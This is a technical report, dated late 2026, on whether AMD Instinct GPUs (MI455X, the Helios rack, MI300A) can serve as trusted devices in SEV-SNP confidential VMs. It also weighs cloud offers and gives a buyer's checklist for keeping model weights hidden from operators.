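Coherent access creates a risk that did not exist in the same form on PCIe. The hypervisor runs on the same processor as the confidential VM, so it could try to map the GPU's memory and read the weights directly. Either the RMP or the GPU has to block this. The RMP could do so if it covers the addresses the processor uses to reach GPU memory, but revision 0.91 requires 4 KB pages, and the 432 GB on each MI455X amounts to more than 100 million of them.

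It is unconfirmed whether AMD has published an equivalent of IDE for the host link. The CDNA 5 white paper describes the link's speed and coherency but not its encryption, and the flyer and launch statement do not refer to a separate specification. AMD may have given one to partners. Anyone planning to use the MI455X in a confidential VM should ask for the document that defines trusted I/O over Infinity Fabric and the first firmware version that implements it.

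### Helios: 72 GPUs through 12 switches

Helios is AMD's design for a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one EPYC processor, and six switch trays with two switches each. Every GPU has 36 links, three to each of the 12 switches.

AMD calls the technology UALoE, for Ultra Accelerator Link over Ethernet. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* explains that AMD's Infinity Fabric protocol runs on top of it. Any two GPUs communicate through exactly one switch, even when they are in the same tray.

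In Helios, data passes between GPUs through a switch, whereas on the older boards it travels directly from one GPU to another. This is a bigger change for security than the number of GPUs. The switch's tray has its own Ryzen processor and boot drive, and the operator configures the network using AMD's Fabric Manager software, which has an agent in the switch chips.

The AES-256-GCM unit could keep the switches from reading the data, but only if the sending GPU encrypts it and the receiving GPU decrypts it. If each link has its own key, the switches decrypt and re-encrypt every packet, and the customer has to trust all 12 of them. The phrase "over the wire" fits both arrangements, and AMD's description of the rack does not make clear which one AMD uses.

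Excluding a suspicious switch would not be a reliable workaround, because the network reroutes traffic automatically. When one switch fails, transfers move to the other 11 and bandwidth drops by about 8%.

AMD's public descriptions also do not explain where the encryption keys come from. There are at least three plausible designs:

- **The GPUs agree on keys among themselves.** The operator never holds them, but each GPU needs a trustworthy list of the other GPUs that belong to the same customer.
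- **The SEV firmware supplies the keys.** It could send them over its SPDM sessions, as it does for PCIe. Each tray has its own processor and its own copy of the firmware, so the copies in different trays would have to authenticate each other.
- **Fabric Manager supplies the keys.** This would protect against a probe on a cable but not against the operator, who runs the software.

Only the first two would protect a customer from a hostile operator, though "encrypted interconnects" would accurately describe all three. A buyer should therefore ask who generates the UALoE keys and who can read them.

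A confidential VM runs on one processor's tray, so it can have at most four GPUs on its own host links. AMD's statement that the VM's security domain extends across several GPUs may refer to those four. A job that uses the full rack needs at least 18 VMs, so the customer has to verify at least 18 SEV-SNP reports and the evidence from 72 GPUs. The VMs also have to confirm that their GPUs exchange data only with each other. AMD has not publicly described how they would do this.

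An operator can divide the rack into Virtual Pods of 4 to 72 GPUs, and the trays in a pod need not be adjacent. AMD describes the pods as isolated, which should protect tenants from one another. However, Fabric Manager sets the boundaries, so a customer who distrusts the operator cannot rely on them without separate evidence. A hostile operator could add its own tray to the customer's pod, and the customer's GPUs would have to block communication with it.

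The network cards provide another path to GPU memory. In Helios they attach directly to the GPUs over UALink, so their accesses probably do not pass through the processor's IOMMU. The GPU would then have to control which data a card may read. According to ServeTheHome, some versions of the tray have slots for other makers' cards, each of which would need its own certificates and measurements.

AMD promises "continuous attestation at every layer" on its Helios product page, along with device identity and encrypted memory and interconnects, but does not define the layers. Complete attestation would have to include the switches unless the GPUs encrypt data end to end. "Encrypted memory" is also unclear, because it could refer only to main memory, which EPYC processors already encrypt, and not to the GPUs' own memory.

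AMD also calls Helios a reference design and "not a product for sale". Other companies build and sell the racks and can adapt the design. A promise about Helios therefore may not hold for every rack, so customers need to confirm it with the company that built the rack they will use.

### The MI450X and MI430X

AMD added the MI450X on 12 November 2026. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) describes it as an MI455X that has 288 GB of memory instead of 432 GB but keeps the links between GPUs and works in the same racks. It presumably has the same host link and raises the same questions.

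The MI430X is for scientific computing and for governments that want their own AI systems. Its host link is unconfirmed. AMD clearly describes an Infinity Fabric host link only for the MI455X, and its MI400 series page lists neither a host link nor security features for the MI430X.

Peddie suggests that the three GPUs are one family of chips with different memory. If that is literally true, the MI430X may have the same connection options as the MI455X, which supports both PCIe Gen 6 and Infinity Fabric. AMD describes the MI455X's PCIe ports as connections for network cards. If a server maker connected an MI430X to its processor by PCIe, the published version of SEV-TIO could apply with far fewer changes.

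AMD's launch statement promises secure boot and encrypted GPU-to-GPU links for the whole MI400 series, including the MI430X. It also mentions "traditional mesh-based HPC deployments", which suggests direct links between GPUs, without the switches used in Helios. AMD names only the MI455X in its commitment to a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O, so support on the MI430X is still an open question.

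### When the GPUs are available

AMD and the press have given different dates for Helios, partly because the dates refer to different stages of production. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported on 24 July that Helios would ship in the coming months. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) gave a slower schedule, with engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

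Later reports support the faster schedule. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that the MI455X shipped in volume in the third quarter. She said that customers including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running. Peddie adds that Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November.

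AMD gives only the year 2027 for the MI430X. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* reports a target of early 2027 for the first shipments, and Peddie's July article gives the first half of that year.

| Product | Date from AMD | Date from the press | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X and Helios | Volume shipments of the GPU in the third quarter of 2026 | The Next Web: mass production in the second quarter of 2027 | Shipping; first racks in use |
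| MI450X | Launched 12 November 2026; no shipping date | Peddie: no shipping date disclosed | Announced |
| MI430X | 2027 | TechRadar: early 2027; Peddie: first half of 2027 | Announced |

The processor is on a similar schedule. AMD began shipping the EPYC 9006 series, also called Venice, in the third quarter, and Su expects cloud providers to offer instances that use it in early 2027.

These dates are for hardware, and none of the announcements includes a date for using an MI455X as a trusted device in a confidential VM. Released Linux kernels cannot yet assign even a PCIe GPU this way. A customer with access to a Helios rack should assume that its confidential mode is unavailable until AMD or the rack's maker names the firmware, driver and kernel versions that support it.

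## The MI300A: processor and GPU on one pool of memory

In the MI300A, the processor cores and the GPU share a package and memory. SEV-TIO is designed for a GPU that reaches the VM's memory over PCIe, so AMD's published procedure does not fit this chip. None of the AMD documents described below gives another procedure, and it is unconfirmed whether the MI300A can run an SEV-SNP VM.

### What is in the package

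The MI300A combines three processor dies with six GPU dies, according to AMD's white paper on the CDNA 3 architecture. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) reports eight Zen 4 cores per processor die, or 24 in total. All nine dies share 128 GB of HBM3, which is fast, stacked memory inside the package. Four I/O dies underneath connect them to the memory over Infinity Fabric.

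The memory has a peak bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s, about 84 times the theoretical limit of a PCIe 5.0 x16 link. The hardware keeps the processor and GPU caches consistent, so the GPU can read what a processor core has just written without copying it. Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*, adapted six scientific programs to use this shared memory. The programs could match or beat the speed of versions that copied data, while using up to 44% less memory.

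### What sharing memory solves

Sharing memory removes both the PCIe link that IDE would encrypt and the copy across it.

The package also makes some physical attacks harder. The interposers used in TEE.fail and Battering RAM need removable memory modules. The MI300A has none, so an attacker would have to tap connections inside the package. This is an inference from the package's construction, and AMD does not advertise it as a security feature.

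Servers usually hold four MI300As, connected by links that cross the circuit board. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh et al., 2024) describes a four-package design in which each MI300A can directly read and write the memory of all four, so private data could travel over these exposed links.

The GPU still makes its own memory requests and has its own firmware, caches and page tables. Wahlgren and colleagues explain that it can read only its own page tables, so Linux copies entries into them from the processor's tables and keeps the two synchronized. SEV-SNP's C-bit is in the processor's tables and controls the cores' memory accesses, so some other mechanism has to tie each GPU access to one VM.

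That mechanism matters even to a VM that never uses the GPU, because an operator who controls the GPU can use it to read the VM's memory if nothing checks the GPU's accesses.

### Does the MI300A support SEV-SNP?

The MI300A might support SEV-SNP, given the origin of its processor dies. Smith and colleagues write that AMD took them from fourth-generation EPYC processors, which support SEV-SNP, and adapted them for stacking.

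But SEV-SNP also depends on hardware outside the cores. On EPYC processors, the memory controllers that encrypt each VM's data are in a separate I/O die. AMD considered reusing that die in an earlier design but developed a new one for the MI300A, so the encryption hardware did not carry over automatically. According to an AMD brief on confidential computing, SEV is unavailable on EPYC 4004 processors, even though they also have Zen 4 cores.

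AMD's SEV page lists features, firmware and certificates by EPYC generation and includes no Instinct product. Without certificates for the MI300A, a customer could not check an attestation report from it. Trusted I/O also first appeared one core generation after the MI300A's Zen 4 cores.

The strongest sign of support is Gigabyte's manual for the G383-R80, an MI300A server, which lists BIOS settings for SEV-SNP. The last column of the table shows what an EPYC host would need.

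| BIOS setting | Gigabyte's default | Needed for SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE (memory encryption) | Auto | Enable |
| SEV-SNP Support | Enable | Enable |
| SNP Memory (RMP Table) Coverage | Auto | Enabled |
| SEV-ES ASID Space Limit | 1 | More than 1 |
| IOMMU | Disabled | Enabled |

The ASID limit reserves identifiers for SEV-SNP VMs, and its default value of 1 leaves none. An SEV-SNP VM therefore would not start with the default settings, even though the "SEV-SNP Support" switch is on.

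These settings do not prove that the feature works. The same BIOS lets the user select up to ten processor dies, but the MI300A has three, so Gigabyte or its BIOS supplier probably copied parts of the menu from an EPYC server.

### The recommended setup rules it out

AMD's instructions for the MI300A conflict with SEV-SNP. A machine passes AMD's acceptance test only if its IOMMU is off, and AMD's tuning guide gives performance as the reason. Linux does not enable SEV-SNP on a host without an active IOMMU, so a machine configured to pass the test cannot host an SEV-SNP VM, even if its hardware supports SEV-SNP.

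Turning the IOMMU off also prevents an operator from safely passing the GPU to an ordinary VM. If the VM's driver gave the GPU a buffer at guest address 8 GB, the GPU would access physical address 8 GB, because no IOMMU would translate the address. That memory may belong to another VM or to the hypervisor.

An operator can turn on the IOMMU, but the machine is then outside the configuration AMD accepts. AMD gives no figure there for the loss in performance.

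### Memory encryption and the GPU

It is unconfirmed whether the MI300A's memory controllers can encrypt with a separate key for each VM. The CDNA 3 white paper and Smith and colleagues describe the controllers' speed and layout but not encryption.

AMD also has a simpler feature, Transparent Secure Memory Encryption (TSME), which encrypts all of memory with one key that the ASP generates at boot. TSME would not protect a VM from its host, because the memory controller decrypts data for any software that can read the address. AMD's *BIOS Settings*, a guide for Instinct servers in general, recommends disabling TSME. That recommendation does not show whether TSME works on the MI300A.

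Encryption in the memory controllers would also not be enough to stop the GPU from reading protected data. The newest copy of a page may still be in a processor core's cache, in plaintext, and the coherent hardware is designed to supply that copy to the GPU. The MI300A also has a 256 MB Infinity Cache between the dies and the memory, which could hold plaintext too, depending on where the encryption engine sat. The hardware would therefore have to check each GPU request before answering it from any cache.

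On an EPYC server, the IOMMU and the Reverse Map Table (RMP) provide that check for PCIe devices. It is not confirmed whether the MI300A's GPU accesses go through either one. The GPU works with the IOMMU off, so it doesn't need the IOMMU to reach memory, but AMD could still route the GPU's accesses through the IOMMU when it is on.

The GPU looks like a PCIe device to software, so an IOMMU could identify it by its PCIe address. AMD's acceptance test expects `lspci` to report a PCIe Gen 5 link with 16 lanes, but AMD writes in the white paper that the design eliminates links between processor and GPU. The reported link is therefore not evidence of a physical connection that IDE could protect.

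### One page from the processor to the GPU

Suppose SEV-SNP works on the MI300A and the operator has assigned the GPU to a confidential VM. The VM has a page of model weights at guest address 8 GB, which the hypervisor has placed at physical address 40 GB. The steps below are inferred from how EPYC processors work, because AMD has not documented this case.

1. A processor core writes the weights to the private page. The data first sits in the core's cache as plaintext. When it leaves for the HBM, the memory controller encrypts it with the VM's key.
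2. The guest's driver adds the page to the GPU's page tables, using guest address 8 GB.
3. The GPU issues a read. The hardware has to translate the guest address to 40 GB and identify the VM that the GPU is working for.
4. The hardware has to check in the RMP that this VM owns the page and that it belongs at guest address 8 GB.
5. If the newest copy is in a cache, the cache supplies it. Otherwise, the memory controller has to decrypt the page with the VM's key.
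6. The GPU receives the weights and keeps a copy in its own cache, which it has to clear before it works for anyone else.

A gap at step 3 or 4 could let the operator direct the GPU to another VM's data. If the key alone were missing at step 5, the GPU would read ciphertext and produce meaningless results. The safest failure would be for the hardware to block the read.

### Three ways to handle the page

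AMD could complete all six steps in hardware, the guest could leave the page unprotected, or the operator could avoid sharing the machine. The assessments in the table are based on reasoning, not tests.

| Design | What it needs | Protection from host software | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU uses the VM's key | Ownership checks on GPU accesses, and evidence about the GPU's firmware | Strong, if AMD has built all of this | A check on very fast memory traffic |
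| The guest puts the data in shared pages | SEV-SNP and a way to assign the GPU | None for data the GPU uses | Possible second copy in the same 128 GB |
| One tenant gets the whole server without a hypervisor | No new hardware | No hypervisor to attack from, but the operator still controls the firmware | No sharing, and no SEV-SNP attestation |

The first design would give a customer what SEV-TIO is designed to provide on PCIe. Its overhead depends largely on page size. At 5.3 TB/s, a GPU reading memory sequentially reaches a new 4 KB page about 1.3 billion times a second. With 2 MB pages, that falls to about 2.5 million, and the hardware could cache recent results. AMD already requires Linux's large-page feature on the MI300A, but the hypervisor would also have to keep the VM's memory in large blocks.

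That could be difficult, because AMD also tells operators to enable memory compaction, in which Linux moves pages to create large free blocks. Compaction inside the guest is harmless, but a host that moved a confidential VM's pages while the GPU was using them could interrupt the job.

Shared pages would be easier to support, but they would expose the weights and could waste memory. A 60 GB model with one private and one shared copy takes up 120 GB, almost all the memory on the package. The guest can avoid the second copy by decrypting the model file directly into shared pages.

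Operators can give one tenant a whole server today. They have to assign the whole server rather than one package, because each MI300A in a typical four-package server can reach the others' memory.

### Dividing the GPU between VMs

AMD lists SR-IOV support for the MI300A, with up to three GPU partitions of two dies each. In its guide to the chip, AMD names a different partitioning mode, CPX. It describes partitioning as a way to isolate workloads but does not mention VMs in the overview. Whether AMD's virtualization software can assign these partitions to VMs is unconfirmed.

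The partitions divide the GPU's compute dies but not the memory. Smith and colleagues explain that the MI300A spreads addresses evenly over all eight memory stacks in both partitioning modes, switching stacks every 4 KB. Two tenants' pages would therefore share every stack, separated only by address translation and access checks. The MI300X, by contrast, can divide its memory into four regions.

SR-IOV separates tenants from each other on the MI300A, as it does on AMD's other Instinct GPUs. AMD does not promise in the white paper that SR-IOV also prevents the operator's driver from accessing a tenant's data.

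### The driver and encrypted pages

It is unconfirmed whether amdgpu, including the code that shares an application's memory with the GPU, works with encrypted pages on the MI300A. Two of AMD's patches show where problems could arise in a server with several packages.

The driver must determine which package holds a page, because the GPU uses different caching rules for nearby and distant memory. Kuehling (2023) added code in *drm/amdgpu* that identifies the package from the page's DMA address, which works only if that address matches the physical one. Yang explains in a later patch that applying the wrong rule to nearby pages causes cache coherence problems, so the processor and the GPU can read different data.

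A confidential VM could upset this in two ways, both of which are inferences:

- **The hypervisor could misreport the layout.** The driver sees guest addresses, so it relies on the hypervisor to describe which memory belongs to which package. A false description could make the GPU compute on stale data. The RMP check would still pass, because the VM would own the page and the guest address would be correct.
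- **The encryption marker could confuse the lookup.** AMD processors mark an encrypted page with a high bit in its address. If that bit remained in the DMA address, the driver might not recognize the page as ordinary memory and would use its default caching rule.

Neither patch mentions encryption, and AMD may handle both cases elsewhere in the driver. A developer who tests the MI300A in a confidential VM should check that a computation both finishes and returns correct results.

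### How an owner could test the chip

Someone with an MI300A server can settle part of the question without waiting for AMD:

1. **Change the BIOS settings** to the values in the table above. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* warns that Linux cannot activate memory encryption if the BIOS has not enabled it.
2. **Check the processor flags.** Boot a recent kernel and look for `sev_snp` in `/proc/cpuinfo`, then check the kernel log for SEV-SNP errors. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD* dates its own host support to version 25.04.
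3. **Start an SEV-SNP VM without the GPU** and request an attestation report. Then find out whether AMD supplies certificates that verify it.
4. **Use the GPU as an attacker.** Write a known pattern to a private page in the VM and have the host program the GPU to read that page's physical address. Repeat the test while the pattern is still in a processor cache.

If the GPU returns the pattern in step 4, the VM's memory is not private on this chip. A blocked read would be encouraging but would not show that the VM itself can use the GPU securely.

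### Supercomputers and whole-server rental

The best-known MI300A system is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. Wahlgren and colleagues report that it has 44,544 MI300As and describe it as the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025. At four MI300As per server, it has 11,136 servers.

Supercomputers usually run jobs directly on the operating system, without VMs, and their users trust the centre that runs the machine. AMD's advice to turn off the IOMMU suits this arrangement.

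A commercial operator can offer something similar by renting out whole MI300A servers. During the rental, the customer shares no memory, GPU or hypervisor with anyone else. The customer still has to trust the operator, which controls the BIOS, the management controller and the building.

The operator also has to clear the memory between customers. Gigabyte's BIOS enables a setting called "DRAM Survives Warm reset" by default. If it works as named, one customer's weights could still be in memory when the next customer's system starts. Cutting the power is safer than a warm reset. TSME would also help, if the MI300A supports it, because it generates a new key at each boot, which makes the old contents unreadable.

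### Is there a successor?

AMD did not continue the APU design in the MI350 series. TechRadar reported in 2025 that AMD considered separate GPUs better for modular systems and large racks, and that there would be no new AI APU "for now". AMD's announced MI400 models are also separate GPUs, although the MI455X's coherent host link gives programmers some of the convenience of an APU.

It is unconfirmed whether AMD plans another data-centre APU. A new one could use later cores that support Trusted I/O, but AMD would still have to extend the ownership checks to a GPU that shares the processor's memory.

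## Judging a cloud offer of confidential AMD GPUs

As of early December 2026, no cloud provider is confirmed to rent out a confidential VM with an Instinct GPU as a trusted device. Released Linux kernels cannot yet assign a GPU this way, so a provider that offers this must be running AMD's development code or its own software. That is possible, but the provider should be able to explain what it runs.

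AMD's definition of Trusted I/O is a useful standard for judging an offer. AMD says TDISP enables a device to authenticate itself, prevent others on the PCIe fabric from intercepting its traffic or impersonating it, attest to its configuration, and isolate the guest's work from the host's driver. An offer that lacks any of these four protections is still open to some attack.

### What providers rent out

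Instinct GPUs are easy to rent without a confidential VM. IBM offers the MI300X in its cloud. Crusoe, a specialist AI cloud, has offered it in Linux VMs since October 2024, according to *How Crusoe was the first to virtualize AMD’s Instinct™ MI 300x GPUs* (Carp, 2025).

Crusoe now does the same with the MI355X. Crusoe's *Virtualizing AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs with AMD Pensando Pollara 400 AI NIC* describes the method, VFIO passthrough, which is Linux's standard way to give a VM direct access to a physical device. Passthrough alone does not make the GPU a trusted device. AMD also wrote its SEV-TIO code for QEMU, but Crusoe runs its VMs with Cloud Hypervisor, which would need equivalent changes.

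It is unconfirmed whether IBM, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud, Crusoe or the other specialist providers of MI300X, MI325X and MI355X machines offer a confidential VM with any of these GPUs.

Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists two machine types, each with one NVIDIA GPU. A3 High combines an H100 with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs, and G4 combines an RTX PRO 6000 with AMD SEV. Google's C4D confidential machine type has EPYC 9005 processors, but Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists it without GPU support.

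Verda's *Confidential compute* describes SEV-SNP VMs that encrypt both processor and GPU memory, so that Verda itself cannot read the data. The GPU model is unconfirmed, and AMD's data sheets for the MI350X and MI355X do not mention GPU memory encryption, so a buyer should first ask Verda which GPU the claim refers to.

### NVIDIA GPUs on AMD processors

Google Cloud's G4 machine is the closest a customer can get today to renting a confidential AMD GPU, although AMD makes only the processor, not the GPU. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview in June in *Verifiable, private AI*, with EPYC 9005 hosts and encrypted traffic between the processor and GPU. Google made it generally available on 7 August, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*.

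According to Google's setup instructions, the customer installs NVIDIA's driver inside the VM and turns on Linux's cryptographic functions, and the driver then opens an SPDM connection to the GPU. In SEV-TIO, the SEV firmware holds that connection instead. NVIDIA's method can work on released kernels because the guest's driver and the GPU protect the data, without the host-side changes that AMD is still adding to Linux.

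For G4's processor, Google specifies plain SEV, the original version of AMD's technology, rather than SEV-SNP. Plain SEV encrypts the VM's memory but has no Reverse Map Table, so a hostile hypervisor can still tamper with that memory. Google uses the name "Confidential VM" for both versions.

The evidence about the VM is also weaker. Google Cloud attests SEV machines through a vTPM, a software version of the security chip that records how a computer started. Edgeless Systems' *Feature status of clouds* explains that Google's hypervisor manages the vTPM, so the customer has to trust the hypervisor. The GPU can still prove its own identity, but the customer can rely less on that proof if the operator can tamper with the VM that checks it.

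NVIDIA also supports using its GPUs with SEV-SNP. According to NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, the early-access version of its confidential containers supported only SEV-SNP hosts and gave each container one Hopper GPU. For larger servers, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives the example of a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. A company that owns such a server avoids the limits of plain SEV and Google's vTPM.

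### Google's TPU 8tx

Google's TPU 8tx, an accelerator system for confidential AI, may match SEV-TIO more closely. Vahdat (2026) announced it on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

AMD's account of the system, as reported by TechRadar, fits all four parts of the yardstick. SEV checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Data stays encrypted in transit, and hardware isolates it while the TPU runs. "Direct access" suggests there is no bounce buffer. TechRadar adds that the TPU has a PCIe Gen 5 interface, which would suit IDE and TDISP.

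SEV-TIO is therefore the most likely mechanism, but this is unconfirmed. Neither TechRadar's article nor *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), the shorter version of AMD's announcement, mentions SEV-TIO or TDISP. Google designs its own accelerators and could have built a different protocol with the same properties.

If Google uses SEV-TIO, the host half of the design is close to commercial use with a large accelerator. That would be a good sign for AMD's own GPUs, but it would not show that any Instinct GPU implements the device half.

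Customers cannot rely on the TPU 8tx yet. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the chip as "Coming soon", with no price or shipping date. TechRadar notes that Google's documentation still rules out attaching TPUs to Confidential VMs.

Google also plans to let selected customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the technology lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' buildings. Google has not published enough to support that argument. SEV-SNP does not protect against physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

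| Offer | Accelerator | Protection on the processor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google A3 High | One NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX | Listed as supported, August 2026 |
| Google G4 | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | AMD SEV on EPYC 9005 | Generally available since 7 August 2026 |
| Google TPU 8tx | Google TPU | AMD SEV on EPYC 9005; use of SEV-TIO unconfirmed | Announced 9 November 2026 |
| Verda Confidential VMs | GPU model unconfirmed | SEV-SNP | Documented, May 2026 |
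| Crusoe VMs | AMD MI300X or MI355X | Confidential VM unconfirmed | MI355X method described, May 2026 |
| IBM Cloud | AMD MI300X | Confidential VM unconfirmed | Documented, February 2026 |

### Questions for the provider

The cheapest questions come first, because a salesperson can answer them by email and they eliminate most weak offers:

1. **Which exact processor and GPU models does the machine have?** Marketing names are unreliable. NVIDIA's template, for example, labels the EPYC 9555 as "Genoa", although it is a Turin processor. The slip does little harm there, but it could mislead a buyer who needs Trusted I/O.
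2. **How does data get from the VM's private memory to the GPU?** A good answer names SEV-TIO and TDISP. An encrypted bounce buffer like NVIDIA's would also be acceptable, if AMD documents such a mode for that GPU. If the data passes unencrypted through shared memory, the offer fails.
3. **Which software makes this work?** The provider should name the versions of the BIOS, SEV firmware, host and guest kernels, GPU firmware, amdgpu and ROCm. Until mainline Linux has the missing phases, the answer should include a development branch or the provider's own code.
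4. **Can the customer have a complete set of sample evidence?** A provider that has this working can produce one in minutes.

NVIDIA's template is a good model for recording the answers because it lists each layer's configuration beside the party responsible for the evidence. This version adapts the idea to an Instinct GPU with SEV-TIO.

| Layer | Requirement | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
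| Processor | EPYC 9005 or later | VM attestation report signed with the VCEK | SEV firmware, with certificates from AMD |
| Host firmware | Current security fixes; on the 9005 series, an SNP security version of at least 5 | The same report | SEV firmware |
| Guest software | Code that the customer has approved | Launch measurement that the customer can reproduce | Provider and customer |
| GPU identity | Genuine Instinct GPU of the promised model | Certificate chain that leads to AMD's root | GPU, with the root certificate from AMD |
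| GPU firmware | Approved version, locked against updates | Fresh measurements and the NO_FW_UPDATE flag | GPU and SEV firmware, with reference values from AMD |
| Assignment | This GPU belongs to this VM | Signed binding report whose REPORT_ID matches the VM's | SEV firmware |
| Links between GPUs | Encryption with keys that the operator cannot read | Documentation and a measurement or setting that the guest can check | AMD |
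| Return of the GPU | Memory erased before the next customer | Reset procedure, confirmed by AMD for that model | Provider and AMD |

The guest software row is easy to underestimate because the launch measurement often covers the guest's firmware, kernel, initial files and kernel command line, but not its disk. If the program that checks the GPU is on the disk, the operator could replace it without changing the measurement. One remedy is to put a hash of the disk's contents on the measured command line and have the kernel reject a disk that doesn't match.

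The provider may also add its own code. Edgeless Systems explains that Azure's confidential VMs start with closed-source firmware that Microsoft signs, so the customer has to trust that firmware too. Microsoft has published an open-source component, OpenHCL, that could replace it. With any provider, the customer should ask who wrote each piece of measured code and whether anyone else can rebuild it from source.

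### Answers that do not suffice

Each of these statements can be true of a machine whose operator can read the customer's model:

- **"The VM is confidential."** This describes the processor side only. The GPU may be an ordinary device that works through shared memory.
- **"The GPU has secure boot."** This gives the guest no evidence and does not stop the operator's driver from reading GPU memory.
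- **"Memory is encrypted."** The provider may mean only the server's main memory, and perhaps encryption with a single key for the whole machine, which does not keep out host software.
- **"The PCIe link is encrypted."** Linux 6.19 can do this for a GPU that still receives its data through shared memory.
- **"AMD SEV extends to GPUs."** AMD does write this in its brief on confidential computing, but only about devices "that support" TDISP. The provider still has to show that its GPU is one of them.
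- **"The attestation passes."** The customer should ask whether the evidence covers the GPU as well as the VM.

A customer can partly test the second question from inside a trial VM. The file `/sys/kernel/debug/swiotlb/io_tlb_used` shows how much of Linux's bounce buffer is in use. The customer first reads a public model file into memory, so that disk traffic does not affect the result, and then watches this value while copying the model to the GPU. If the value jumps during the copy, the data is probably passing through shared memory. A steady value is weaker evidence that it is not, because the driver can also allocate shared memory directly.

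### An offer that fails

Suppose a provider advertises "Confidential MI300X", with eight GPUs in an SEV-SNP VM, encrypted memory, secure boot and attestation. A company wants to run a 140 GB model on it and keep the weights secret from the provider.

The company asks for the processor model, and the provider names the EPYC 9534. This is a Genoa processor, which lacks Trusted I/O. AMD also documents no encrypted bounce buffer for the MI300X, so the weights would cross shared memory in plaintext. The offer therefore fails on the first question, even though everything in the advertisement may be accurate.

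The provider then proposes a newer machine with eight MI355X GPUs, EPYC 9575F processors and Linux 6.19. It sends lspci output that shows a secure stream for every GPU. If the output is genuine, the GPUs support all three protocols, which is real progress.

The company asks for a binding report, but the provider cannot produce one because Linux 6.19 cannot bind a GPU to a VM. The second machine protects the PCIe traffic from a probe, but the provider's own software can still access the weights.

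### An offer that would pass

Now suppose that in 2027 another provider offers one MI350P per VM on EPYC 9555 hosts, for models that fit on a single card. It sends the following:

- a statement from AMD that the MI350P supports TDISP as an SEV-TIO device from a named firmware version
- the versions of all the host software and the source code of the guest's kernel and firmware
- a sample VM report signed with the VCEK, the GPU's certificate chain and measurements, and a signed binding report
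- directions to AMD's own website for the GPU root certificate and the reference measurements

The company rebuilds the guest from source and gets the expected launch measurement. It sets up a server that releases a dummy key only after the ten checks described earlier, and the VM receives the key. The bounce buffer stays almost unused while a public model loads.

The company then tries cases that should fail. The provider attaches the card without binding it, and the server withholds the key. The company replays the previous day's evidence, and the server rejects it because the random number is old. Finally, the provider unbinds the card during a job and binds it again, and the guest repeats its checks before reopening its memory to the card. These tests mainly find mistakes in the company's own code, since the provider is cooperating.

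Restarts also need testing. Verda warns that its confidential VMs cannot reboot from inside the guest, so the customer has to shut them down and start them from outside. With a trusted GPU, each start also requires a new binding and new evidence, and the key server has to handle this automatically.

This offer passes if the company wants protection from the provider's software and remote administrators. It doesn't protect against a technician with a memory probe, so even this offer is inadequate if the company's threat model includes people with physical access to the servers. The company also remains exposed to any flaw in the GPU's firmware.

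A single card also avoids the hardest item in the checklist, the links between GPUs. Several MI350Ps in one VM would have to communicate through the VM's private memory, which is slower.

### Options for someone who needs AMD GPUs now

**A dedicated server**, bought or rented whole, is the most practical choice for most workloads. It runs ordinary ROCm at full speed, can use all eight GPUs and the mesh between them, and has no hypervisor belonging to someone else. Carp notes that most providers of AMD GPUs offer either containers or "bare metal", meaning a physical server without a hypervisor. With a container, however, the provider still runs the operating system kernel and can read everything the GPU processes.

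With a rented server, the provider remains a possible attacker, and the previous tenant may have left altered firmware behind. Buying the server and keeping it in the company's own building removes the provider as a possible threat, but the company's administrators, burglars and the supply chain remain.

**A confidential VM with the GPU outside the boundary** needs no new hardware or kernel, and it works when the customer can keep the secret out of the data the GPU processes. A hospital could decrypt patient records inside an SEV-SNP VM, remove names and other identifiers, and send only the remaining text to an ordinary GPU server. The VM would then match the answers to the patients.

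The GPU's operator can still read everything the GPU receives, including the model, and can change the answers. Removing names doesn't protect people if the rest of a record identifies them, as a rare diagnosis in a small town might. Running the first layers of the model in the VM and sending their output to the GPU adds little protection, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct part of the text from that output. This option suits public models and data whose exposure the customer could tolerate.

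**Another firm's accelerator** is the only one of these options that offers a documented confidential GPU in a public cloud today. Moving from ROCm to NVIDIA's software may be fairly easy for a team that uses standard PyTorch models, but will take more work for one with hand-written GPU code. Google's confidential GPU VMs have just one GPU each and do not support multi-machine clusters, so a model that needs four MI355Xs will not fit. The budget should include Google's surcharge for confidential computing and an NVIDIA licence fee, which Google waived only during the G4 preview.

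The customer has to trust Google's hypervisor more on G4 than on an SEV-SNP host. Physical attacks remain possible on both.

**Waiting** makes sense if the model or data must stay secret from the operator and the work requires an Instinct GPU. It exposes nothing, but the project must stop or continue with only public data. The most useful signs to watch for are an AMD document that names an Instinct model together with TDISP, a public root certificate for AMD's GPUs, and a mainline kernel that can bind and accept a device.

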